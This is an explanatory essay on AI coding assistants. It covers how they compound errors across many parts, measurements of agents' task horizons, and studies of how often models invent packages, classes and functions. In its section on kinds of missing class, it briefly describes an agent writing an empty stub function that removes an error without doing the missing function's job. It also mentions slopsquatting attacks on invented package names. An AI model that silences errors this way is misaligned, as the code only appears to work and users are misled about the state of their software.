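# Whether AI coding assistants can write complex software, and why they refer to classes and APIs that do not exist

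## Coding assistants, software libraries and the claim in question

An AI coding assistant is a product that uses a language model to write or change software. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. GitHub Copilot, a well-known early example, appeared in June 2021 and completed code as a programmer typed. The assistants of late 2026 take a written request, work on it alone for an hour or more, and return changes that may involve every file in a project.

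People have complained from the start that AI coding assistants fail on programs with many interacting parts and call classes and functions that do not exist. Some sceptics conclude from this that AI will not soon write the software of its own successors. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of how a model produces code and how modern programs depend on code written by other people.

### How a language model writes code

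A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words that each have a number. In an example from programmer Simon Willison's *How coding agents work*, the text "the cat sat on the " becomes six such numbers. The model takes in the sequence so far (the prompt) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

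A language model generates code the same way it generates prose. After the words "a python function to download a file" and an opening line of code, the probable continuation is a function body that resembles the many download functions in the training data. The model does not check names against a list of existing functions as it generates them. Both real and invented names can appear because their tokens are probable at that point, so an invented name can look as natural as a real one.

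What counts as probable depends on the training data, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first Copilot. The researchers collected its Python files in May 2020 from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering. Copilot opened to testers thirteen months later, so the data lacked any functions added or renamed in popular libraries during that time. Newer models have later cutoffs, but the gap can still be long. In April 2026 Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode, which ran on an older model, gave April 2024 as its cutoff.

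The other limit is the context window, the number of tokens that a model can take in at once. The request, the project's files, any documentation and the code written so far must all fit in it. The model also keeps nothing from one run to the next, so the software around it sends the whole conversation again at every turn.

A model therefore has two sources of facts about a library, what it learned in training and the text in its context window. The text in the window can make up for gaps in training. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, advises programmers to paste in a few dozen lines of example code when a model handles a library badly. If a project is too big for the window, a person or a program has to choose which parts to include.

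### A short program and its vocabulary

This Python program defines a way to download a web page:

```python
import requests

def download(address):
    response = requests.get(address, timeout=10)
    return response.text
```

`requests` is a package, also called a library, which is a bundle of reusable code that programmers install by name. It does not come with Python but from PyPI, Python's public registry of packages (JavaScript programmers use npm, and Rust programmers use crates.io). The `import` line makes the installed package available to the program. A package contains modules, usually single files, which hold functions and classes.

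A function is a named piece of code that does one job. The program defines a function, `download`, with one parameter, `address`, which is a slot for a value that the caller supplies. It also calls the package's function `get` and supplies values for two of its parameters, the page's address and the number of seconds to wait for the server. `get` returns an object of the class `Response`. A class is a template that defines what data its objects hold and what operations they offer, and every `Response` object provides the page's content under the name `text`. A package's API consists of all the classes, functions and parameters through which outside code can use it.

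The names have to match the API exactly. Suppose a model writes `retries=3` where the program has `timeout=10`. That looks reasonable because many download tools have a setting for retries, but `get` has no such parameter, so the program stops with an error. `requests.download(address)` would fail too. Both are invented references, meaning mentions in code of a package, class, function or parameter that does not exist. Researchers usually call them "hallucinations", a word that also covers other things. Setting `timeout=0.01` would be a code error, or ordinary bug, because every name is real but the program stops waiting before most servers can answer.

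Python reports a wrong function or parameter name only when it runs the line containing that name, so an invented reference in a branch that rarely runs can go unnoticed for months.

### What an agent adds

A coding agent consists of a model and a program, often called a harness, that can act on the model's output. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* defines agents as software that runs "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is an ordinary function, such as one that opens a file or runs a command. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt and specifies a format for requesting one. When the model's output contains such a request, the harness extracts it, runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. According to Willison, most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and a crude loop takes a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes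 much more work.

For the download program, the agent might read the project's files, write the version with `retries=3`, and run it. Python's error message, which names the unexpected parameter, then goes into the context window and makes a correction far more probable in the model's next output. The agent can also find the real parameters in the installed package's source code. It edits the line, runs the tests, and continues until they pass or it gives up. Since 2025, the leading models have also produced reasoning, which is text that works through the problem, before they answer. Willison finds this especially useful for tracing a bug back through a chain of function calls.

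The loop automatically gives the model evidence from outside, but the model still makes predictions in the same way. With a 2021 autocomplete tool, a programmer had to run the code, read the error and fix it.

### From completed lines to delegated projects

GitHub (2021) announced Copilot as an "AI pair programmer" that suggested whole lines or entire functions. Early testers gave mixed reports, several of which the technology site Hackaday collected in August 2021. One developer took two hours to build a small quiz app with Copilot and estimated that writing it by hand would have taken about 15 minutes. Another thought suggestions of two or three lines were worth checking but longer blocks were not. Hackaday concluded that Copilot was ambitious autocompletion, produced by a model with no awareness of the code it wrote.

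Coding agents became products in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code that February, and OpenAI's agent (which reuses the name Codex) and Google's Gemini CLI work similarly. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, tried agents on nanochat, a project of around 8,000 lines that trains and runs a small chatbot, and found them unhelpful on balance. Willison reports that Karpathy found them good at boilerplate, the routine code common on the internet, but that on nanochat they kept misreading code that departed from the usual patterns.

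Karpathy's opinion changed within months. Fortune (2026) reports that in December 2025 Karpathy noticed that agents were writing 80% of his code, whereas he had earlier written 80% by hand. In February 2026, in a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", while allowing for "a number of asterisks". This is one programmer's experience, not a measurement, but it carries some weight because he had described the agents' failures in detail only four months earlier.

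By the summer of 2026, agents were submitting most of the changes to Willison's projects, and the developer Jarred Sumner had used Claude to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in a port of more than a million lines. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. An observation about "AI coding" from 2021 therefore describes a weaker model in a product that could not run the code it wrote.

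### The sceptical argument in three steps

Put in its plainest form, the argument goes:

1. Coding assistants cannot combine many interacting parts into one working program.
2. They call packages, classes and functions that do not exist.
3. So they cannot write their own successors, since the software that builds and runs an AI system has many parts and leans on many libraries.

Both premises began as fair observations. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that the company's Codex model could call functions and variables that were "undefined or outside the scope of the codebase", and that it struggled as specifications grew longer or described whole systems. Invented names strongly influenced opinion afterwards. In March 2025 Willison wrote that developers complained surprisingly often that a model had made up a method or an entire library, and that this had destroyed their confidence in the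 model.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if three other conditions hold. First, the premises must be true of a current model working with its tools, not only of a model writing code without them. Second, an invented name must go unnoticed long enough to do damage. Willison argued that it usually does not, because the first run of the code exposes it. In the same essay, he warned that the real danger lies in mistakes that no compiler or interpreter catches, so someone who gives up the second premise can still have plenty to worry about. Third, the software behind an AI system must be complex in the way that defeats assistants, which is a factual question about that software.

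The conclusion is also ambiguous, since it could mean either that AI cannot write its successor alone or that AI does not hasten its successor. The two premises support the first claim much better than the second. *The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, a post from the Copilot preview period, addressed the claim that models trained on code bring full automation no closer. It mostly set aside the models' weaknesses and argued that such models already made the engineers who build them slightly more productive, for instance when those engineers met an unfamiliar API, and that faster engineers would produce a better model sooner. A commenter objected that better nootropics (drugs meant to sharpen thinking) might speed up programmers too, and that it would be odd to count them as progress towards automation. This is a good objection to the post's wording, but the feedback the post describes could still be real.

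Karpathy made another version of the argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy said that agents were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before, which is the kind that people building new models want, and gave this as a reason to expect slower progress. This version is about novelty, so it could apply even to an agent that kept a thousand parts in order and never misnamed a function.

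### Three ways for a class not to exist

"It refers to a class that does not exist" can describe three situations, and they call for different responses.

In one, the model's code relies on something that an outside library does not have. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gives the example of code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a module that does not exist. Debugging cannot make that import work, so the assistant has to check the library's documentation or the installed package and replace the name with a real one.

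In another, the user asks for something that does not exist or cannot be done. Dasu and colleagues asked models to load settings from a file using the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which nobody had published. They also asked for things that are mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory, however many items there are. A model that writes code for such a request is, in a sense, following instructions, but it should tell the user that the package does not exist or that the task is impossible, and offer the closest feasible alternative.

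A class may also not exist because nobody has written it yet. Suppose the download program should keep a copy of each page and never fetch the same page twice. The project may need its own class, say `PageArchive`, that follows its rules about what to keep and for how long. Somebody has to decide what the class stores and which operations it offers, then write and test it. Nearly every program starts out needing classes that have not been written. It would be absurd for a coding assistant to refuse to write `PageArchive` because it does not exist, or to search the registry for a package that happens to have that name.

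It is often impossible to distinguish these cases from a single line of code. If a model writes `PageArchive().save(page)`, the line is correct if the class is defined elsewhere in the project, and only premature if the model is about to define it. If the model never defines the class, Python raises the same undefined-name error as it would for a class that the model wrongly expected a library to supply. Chen and colleagues' phrase for Codex's mistaken calls covers both faults.

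Mixing up the cases leads to bad repairs. When a library function is missing, an agent can write an empty function with the same name, which removes the error without doing what the missing function was meant to do. An agent asked for `dotenv-vault-lite` could properly write a few lines that read the settings file, as long as it tells the user that no such package exists. If it tries to install the package instead, the attempt will normally fail. However, if an attacker has registered a harmful package under the invented name (a practice called slopsquatting), the installation succeeds without warning.

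The sceptical argument's second premise is about the library that lacks the expected function. A successor to today's AI systems may well need classes that no library contains, but those classes would have to be designed. Whether assistants can design them is a question for the first premise and for Karpathy's point about new code.

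## Why a program gets harder to write with each added part

The sceptic's first premise, that coding assistants cannot combine many interacting parts, is hard to test without a measure of complexity. A useful measure is the number of parts that must all be right and fit together. By this measure, a long program is not always complex. Ten functions that change the same data can be harder to write than a thousand unrelated scripts, each of which is a small, separate task.

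### Chained operations, 2021 and later

In 2021 OpenAI's Codex team ran an experiment that isolates this kind of complexity. They defined 13 simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character, and asked Codex to write programs that chained several of them. The largest model's pass rate fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added operation. At that rate, five extra operations would divide the pass rate by between 32 and 243. The team pointed out that a human programmer who can write a chain of two such operations should be able to write one of any length.

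Codex also failed to match operations to the right variables. In one request, the function was supposed to take four numbers, x, y, z and w, add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four. Codex computed y + 3 and x − 4 correctly, but it didn't subtract 4 from w, and it returned only z times w. The code runs, but it never uses the values it computed for x and y.

Codex produced its answers without first working through the steps. Models that reason first get through much longer chains. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave chains of arithmetic to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each step multiplied the previous result by one given number and added another. Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%), or about 99.4% per step. The comparable figure for Codex is 33% to 50% for each string operation added to the chain. The comparison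 is loose because arithmetic is not code, but the gap is very large, even though Qwen3-8B was far from the strongest model of its time.

### How small error rates multiply

Suppose a program has n parts, and each has the same probability p of being right, which includes fitting with the rest. If the parts succeed or fail independently and nobody corrects anything, the probability that the whole program works is

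P = pⁿ

If each part of a program has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a program of 20 parts has a 36% chance of working, and a program of 100 parts has a 0.6% chance.

A repair step that catches and fixes 90% of the errors, such as tests that an agent runs after writing each part, would reduce the error rate per part from 5% to 0.5%. This would raise p to 0.995, and the program of 100 parts would work 61% of the time.

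| Chance that one part is right | 20 parts | 100 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

If the error rate per part falls tenfold, a program can have about ten times as many parts with the same chance of working. A program has an even chance of working when its number of parts is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. That is about 14 parts when each part has a 95% chance of being correct, 140 at 99.5% and 1,400 at 99.95%.

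The formula is weaker support for scepticism about coding assistants than it seems, because it doesn't set a particular size of program that they can't write. At any fixed error rate, however small, a large enough program will almost certainly fail, but the size assistants can manage grows when models make fewer errors or catch more of them. Anyone who claims that assistants cannot combine many parts needs to specify how many parts and how errors can be corrected.

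### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that no errors get corrected. This was nearly true of autocomplete, but agents do correct some of their errors. The 90% in the example is only an illustration, and real repair is uneven because compilers and tests detect some kinds of error far better than others. A mismatch between two parts may go unnoticed until both are written, and by then other parts may depend on the mistake. Repairs can also break code that worked.

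The formula also assumes that every part is equally difficult. If a model averages 95% across 20 parts, but gets one of them, a new algorithm, right only 30% of the time and the other 19 right 98.4% of the time, the chance of a working program falls from 36% to 22%. Even if the model got the 19 easy parts right every time, the chance would be only 30%. The number of parts therefore understates the difficulty of a program that has one such part among a lot of routine code. Karpathy has made a similar complaint, that agents struggle with code nobody has written before.

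Errors in different parts of a program are not independent, because they often share a cause. For example, the functions that touch `PageArchive` will probably all be correct or all be wrong, depending on whether the agent understands how long the archive should keep a page. This makes the whole program more likely to work than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where either every part works or none does, the whole program is as likely to work as any single part, so P equals p at any size.

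Connections between parts have the opposite effect. Twenty parts can form 190 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If every pair is a chance for a mismatch, p falls as the program grows, and P drops faster than the formula predicts. Programmers divide software into modules and classes with small APIs largely to prevent this. When each part uses only three others, the number of connections grows in proportion to the number of parts. A program's design therefore partly determines how fast it gets harder to write.

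### Classes whose methods share data

A class is a convenient small test of whether parts of a program work together, because its functions (called methods) use the same stored data. *CodeEval* (Brahman and Mahoor, 2026) gives the example of a class called `UniqueList`. Its constructor must reject a starting list that contains duplicates, its `append` method must refuse an item that is already there, and its `elements` property must return the current list. Each takes a few lines, but if the constructor stores the list under one name and `append` looks for it under another, the class fails even though each method looks reasonable alone.

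CodeEval contains 602 hand-written Python problems, of which 374 require a function and 228 a class. Brahman and Mahoor ran 15 models on them, all from 2025 or earlier, and 13 scored lower on classes. The drop varied a lot. GPT-4.1 scored 91.4% on functions and 89.0% on classes, a difference within the margin of error, while Claude Opus 4 fell from 88.6% to 78.4%. The two exceptions were older Command R models. One of them scored 3.3% on functions and 50.2% on classes, an odd result that may reflect the format of its answers more than its skill.

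These scores probably understate how errors compound, because CodeEval gives partial credit. A solution that passes seven of ten tests earns 0.7. Under the pⁿ model, the chance that all n parts work falls as n grows, but the average share of working parts stays at p. A class with one broken method can therefore earn most of the marks even though it is useless to a program that needs that method.

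Class-level testing goes back to ClassEval, a 2023 set of 100 Python tasks that gave the model a skeleton of each class to fill in. CodeEval describes the class in words and leaves more of the structure to the model. Both use self-contained exercises, but a class in a working project usually depends on other classes that the request doesn't describe. In 2025 tests, models scored much lower on classes taken from real projects than on synthetic ones.

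### From parts to half-lives

Counting parts works for chains and small classes, but programmers would divide a real project into parts differently. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task by the time a human would need for it, and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. The chance of completing the work is then the same whether we treat it as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks.

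A constant chance of failure produces the same curve as radioactive decay. If T is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time (its half-life), its chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. If T is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time, then the longest task it can complete with probability q is T × ln q / ln 0.5. This is 0.32T for 80% success and 0.0145T for 99%. An agent with a half-life of ten hours could therefore do tasks of a little over three hours with 80% reliability, but only tasks of under nine minutes with 99% reliability.

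Ord tested the idea on data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which had run agents on 170 tasks with known human completion times. The decay curve fitted about as well as METR's curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 59 minutes and an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks. The half-life model predicts an 80% chance at 19 minutes. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise, and took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recovered poorly from their mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people correct themselves better, but the human data also mixed people of different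 ability, which alone could flatten the curve.

### What METR has measured

An agent's 50% time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task that the agent has an even chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals new problems. The time horizon is therefore a rough measure of the complexity the sceptic means.

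METR's time horizon estimate has risen quickly, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because the test suite had too few hard tasks left and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

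METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the failure rate is constant, a model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about 13 hours 80% of the time and tasks of about 35 minutes 99% of the time. The 35-minute figure is an extrapolation, because METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

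The growth rate of the time horizons is better established than their lengths. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Faisal reports that human times in the new suite are mostly estimates too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how uncertainty in human times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

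Performance on everyday work looks much weaker. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task their models can complete with 80% reliability. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade. METR's tasks also come with everything needed to do them, whereas real work relies on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code.

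Some of the gap could come from tasks that are impossible for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password. Suppose 15% of the tasks that employees assign are like this. An agent must then succeed on 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, and under the half-life model that cuts the 80% horizon from 0.32 to 0.09 of the half-life. This would account for a factor of nearly four, but most of the gap would remain unexplained.

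### Is the failure rate constant?

An agent's chance of failure per minute probably does not stay constant during a task, although whether it rises or falls is disputed. Zhao reports that Ord abandoned the constant rate in 2026, after an analyst named Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), to agents' results. Here s sets the scale, and κ = 1 gives the constant rate. A κ below 1 means that the chance of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

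If an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, it does better on long tasks than an agent with a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon. With κ = 0.6, it succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as that horizon, instead of 25%. But more of its failures come early, so 99% success requires tasks about 1,160 times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with 69 times shorter at a constant rate. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, that means tasks of about two minutes instead of 35.

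However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. An agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be 2.6 hours. At twice that length it would still succeed 36% of the time, because nearly all of its successes there would come from the easier group. Its failure rate would seem to fall, even though it is constant on every task. Zhao proves that the curves in question are compatible with constant, falling and even rising rates within tasks, so fitting them cannot show which of these is correct.

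METR's repeated runs show that tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a fair coin toss, all six runs of a task (METR's usual number) would have the same result only about 3% of the time. A 50% horizon often means that some tasks of that length are safe to delegate, while the model will almost always fail others, and trying again will not help much.

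The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a human two minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

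Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs, which contain information that the overall curve lacks. For the five strongest models in the 2025 release, the runs suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, as one would expect if errors compound. This conclusion holds only if the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps would be as a complete short task.

The arithmetic chains tested that condition directly, and it did not hold. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to step 48. In a second experiment, failures on steps 19 to 24 rose from 1.8% to 13.4%. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added 144 tokens, far too few to approach the limit of the context window. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop with chains of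 48 and 96 steps. So p depends on n, at least for small models doing arithmetic, and a model can get a part wrong in a larger job even if it handles that part well alone.

When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24, Qwen3-8B's failure rate returned to roughly its level on short chains. Zhao knew that result in advance, but a programmer who divides a large job this way needs a way to check each piece before building on it.

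## Invented packages, classes and functions: what counts and how often they occur

The sceptic's second premise is that coding assistants call packages, classes and functions that do not exist. Published figures for how often this happens range from under 1% to 84%, mainly because researchers count different things. Some count only names that have never existed, while others also count missing import lines.

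### The perfect debugger test

An invented reference names something that does not exist, whereas a code error involves only real things. Dasu and colleagues suggest treating a problem as a code error if a perfect debugger could fix it without replacing what the code refers to.

Their example of an error is a quicksort, a standard sorting method, that splits the list at the wrong place. Quicksort exists, so the debugger moves the boundary and the program sorts correctly. In the page-downloading program, `get` doesn't accept a `retries` parameter, whatever its value, so the debugger has to replace it with something that exists.

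A real function that is wrong for the job is harder to classify. Dasu and colleagues call it an error if the function could satisfy the request under some reading, and a hallucination if the model's output misstates what the function does. Their "hallucination" category is broad and includes false claims in comments and explanations. The sceptic's complaint is only about names of things that don't exist. By that standard, a real function in the wrong place is a code error, even if the output describes it falsely.

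### What models invent

The most basic kind of invented reference is a whole package. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto`. OpenTelemetry, a project that makes monitoring tools, has 170 packages on npm under the prefix `@opentelemetry`, but that is not one of them. (Only the owner of such a prefix can publish under it, so no attacker can take this name.)

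A model can also get the import path (the address of a class or function inside a library) wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) reports that models imported the class `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models`, part of LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. The class exists, but it is now in a separate package, `langchain_openai`. Another file imported `OpenAIGym`, a class that does not exist, from OpenAI's real Python package.

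Invented methods and parameters often resemble real ones. One model tested by Dasu and colleagues used the method `shutdownNow` on a `BlockingQueue`, a standard Java class for passing items between threads. `BlockingQueue` has no such method. Java's `shutdownNow` belongs to another part of the standard library and stops a pool of worker threads. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that supplied a `punctuation_pattern` parameter to `CountVectorizer`, a class that counts the words in a text. The class has no such parameter, but it does have `token_pattern`.

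Finally, a name can be outdated, meaning it was right in one version of the library but is wrong in the version the project uses. The path to `ChatOpenAI` is an example, so one reference can belong to two of these kinds.

### Hard cases

Whether a function exists depends on the version of the library. Miranda-Pena and colleagues describe `use_line_collection`, which a model passed to a plotting function in the Python library Matplotlib, as an imaginary parameter, but older versions of Matplotlib accepted it. The fairest method is therefore to judge a reference against the version that the project uses, and to count names found only in other versions as outdated, separately from names that no version has ever had. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) does this for three large Python libraries.

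Even with the version fixed, it can be hard to establish what exists. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, had a class called `torch.Size` from its earliest releases, but the official documentation left it out until July 2024. For years, anyone relying on the documentation alone would have marked correct code as wrong. Parameters cause similar trouble. The definition of `get` in the `requests` package lists neither `timeout` nor `retries`. It accepts any extra parameters and passes them to another function, which accepts `timeout` but rejects `retries`. An automatic check based only on the definition of `get` would flag both as invented.

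A Python module can also have a different name from the package that contains it. `import sklearn` is correct, but the package to install is called `scikit-learn`. A researcher who looks up names from import lines on PyPI can therefore mistake correct code for an invention, as Churilov did in the first three versions of the paper. But a wrong name in an install command is a real fault, because `pip install` fetches whatever package has the exact name it is given.

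An invented package name can also become real if somebody registers it. Churilov therefore judges a name by whether it existed when the model wrote it. If the package appeared a week later, the reference still counts as invented, even though the same line of code would now install something.

Sometimes the name belongs to an unrelated package. MiniMax-M2.7, another model in Dasu and colleagues' tests, recommended `pywfm` for reading waveform files from an oscilloscope. PyPI has had a package of that name since 2015, but it is for a statistical method called factorization machines. This is still effectively an invention, because the package the model described doesn't exist. A registry lookup would not catch it, so only someone who reads what `pywfm` does would notice.

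### Why error messages overstate the problem

Running the code and counting Python's error messages is a simpler method, but it also counts errors that have other causes. Miranda-Pena and colleagues used it to test six models on three sets of tasks, and reported that 8.1% to 40% of responses used library features that don't exist. That figure includes every response that stopped with one of four types of Python error. One of these, `AttributeError`, means that the code tried to use something an object doesn't have. An invented method causes that error, but so does a real method when an earlier step has returned the wrong kind of object, or nothing at all. A lesser problem is that the models were old or small, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and an open model with 2 billion parameters.

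The team then examined 600 of these failures by hand and traced only 6% to 15% of those in each set to a mismatch with the library's definitions, which weakens the headline figure. Between 34% and 57% came from the flow of data and control through the program. For example, averaging one column of a table returns a different type of object from averaging two, and the code that follows may expect the other type. In two of the three sets, more than a third came from unclear tasks, such as requests that mentioned a "Dataset" without saying what type of object it was. By the debugger test, most of these failures are code errors or faults in the tasks.

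### One hundred files built on unstable frameworks

Majdoub and colleagues avoided that problem by reading the code. They chose 100 GitHub projects that used LangChain, AutoGen or CrewAI, frameworks for building applications and agents on language models. They turned each project into a written request, gave the requests to models, and compared the resulting imports with the official documentation. Two people labelled the errors, and their labels agreed closely.

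Of the 100 files, 84 had at least one library error, and the total was 228.

| Error | Number | Files affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path to something real | 93 | 81 |
| Import line missing | 79 | 54 |
| Invented library, module or class | 28 | 25 |
| Outdated import | 17 | 17 |
| Import never used | 11 | 9 |

The 84% figure is easy to misread. Missing and unused imports make up 90 of the 228 errors, and those are ordinary code errors because everything involved exists. Only 28 errors, or 12%, were inventions in the strict sense. The share rises to 53% if it includes wrong paths, where the class exists but the path to it does not. A programmer can usually fix a wrong path by changing one line, but an invented class may have no real counterpart, and then the programmer has to find another way to do the job.

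Majdoub and colleagues name Mistral and DeepSeek among the models that wrote the files but don't give versions, so readers can't tell how old or strong the models were. The choice of frameworks also puts the models at a disadvantage, because LangChain and its rivals frequently move classes between modules. Code that was correct when a model's training data ended may fail a few months later. Majdoub and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to more stable libraries.

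A newer model, GPT-5.2, made the same kind of mistake on a similar task. Asked for a LangChain program that answers questions about a PDF, it wrote about 60 lines, and three of the import statements didn't work with the current version of LangChain. All three tried to import real parts of LangChain from their old locations.

The team also ran five named models on 300 further tasks, drawn from recently created or maintained projects and covering two more frameworks. Writing from memory, GPT-5 made 168 library errors, or 0.56 per task, compared with 2.28 per file in the first survey. Of the 168 errors, 28 were invented libraries, about one for every 11 tasks. Llama 3, an older open model, made 339 errors, including 48 invented libraries. Mistral made 302 errors, almost as many as Llama 3, but invented only 20 libraries, the fewest of the five.

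### Invented packages in 2024

Package names are easier to study at scale because a registry lists every package that exists. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard baseline, using 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. Half of the requests were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages, to cover a wide range of tasks.

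The samples contained 2.23 million mentions of packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were invented, with 205,474 different invented names. Invented packages made up an average of 5.2% of mentions for the commercial models, all from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.6% in Python and 4.0% in JavaScript. CodeLlama 7B, a small open model, had the highest, at 26% and 36%.

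Most of these mentions came from answers to separate questions rather than from the code itself. Install commands appeared in only about 7% of the output, so Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages its finished code needed and which would help with the original task. They instructed the model to begin its answer with a package name and gave it no way to reply that working code needed no package, which may have encouraged some inventions.

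The install commands give a rough check on this. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, 3.8% of the packages in install commands were invented, nearly the same as its overall rate. For CodeLlama 7B, the figure was 16%, compared with 26% overall. The way the models were asked seems to have mattered little for the best model but may have made the weak ones look worse than they would in normal use.

Many of the invented names recurred. The researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. However, 81% of the invented names came from only one model.

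### Invented packages in 2026

Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. Churilov took package names from the install commands and import statements in them, without asking the models follow-up questions.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
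| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The rates per response are lower because many responses mention no package. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned about 30,000 packages in almost 40,000 responses. GPT-5.4-mini's rate per response is low partly because it declined or returned no usable code for 32% of the requests. About 3.1% of its other responses contained an invented package.

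The best of these models invents packages about as often as GPT-4 Turbo, the best of 2024. This is surprising, given how much models improved at coding in those two years, but the two studies collected package names differently, so small differences between them mean little. The clearest change among open models is that DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in the new group, invents packages about as often as the closed models. All five models now invent packages more often in Python (4.4% to 6.0% of mentions) than in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%), whereas in 2024 the average rate was higher in JavaScript.

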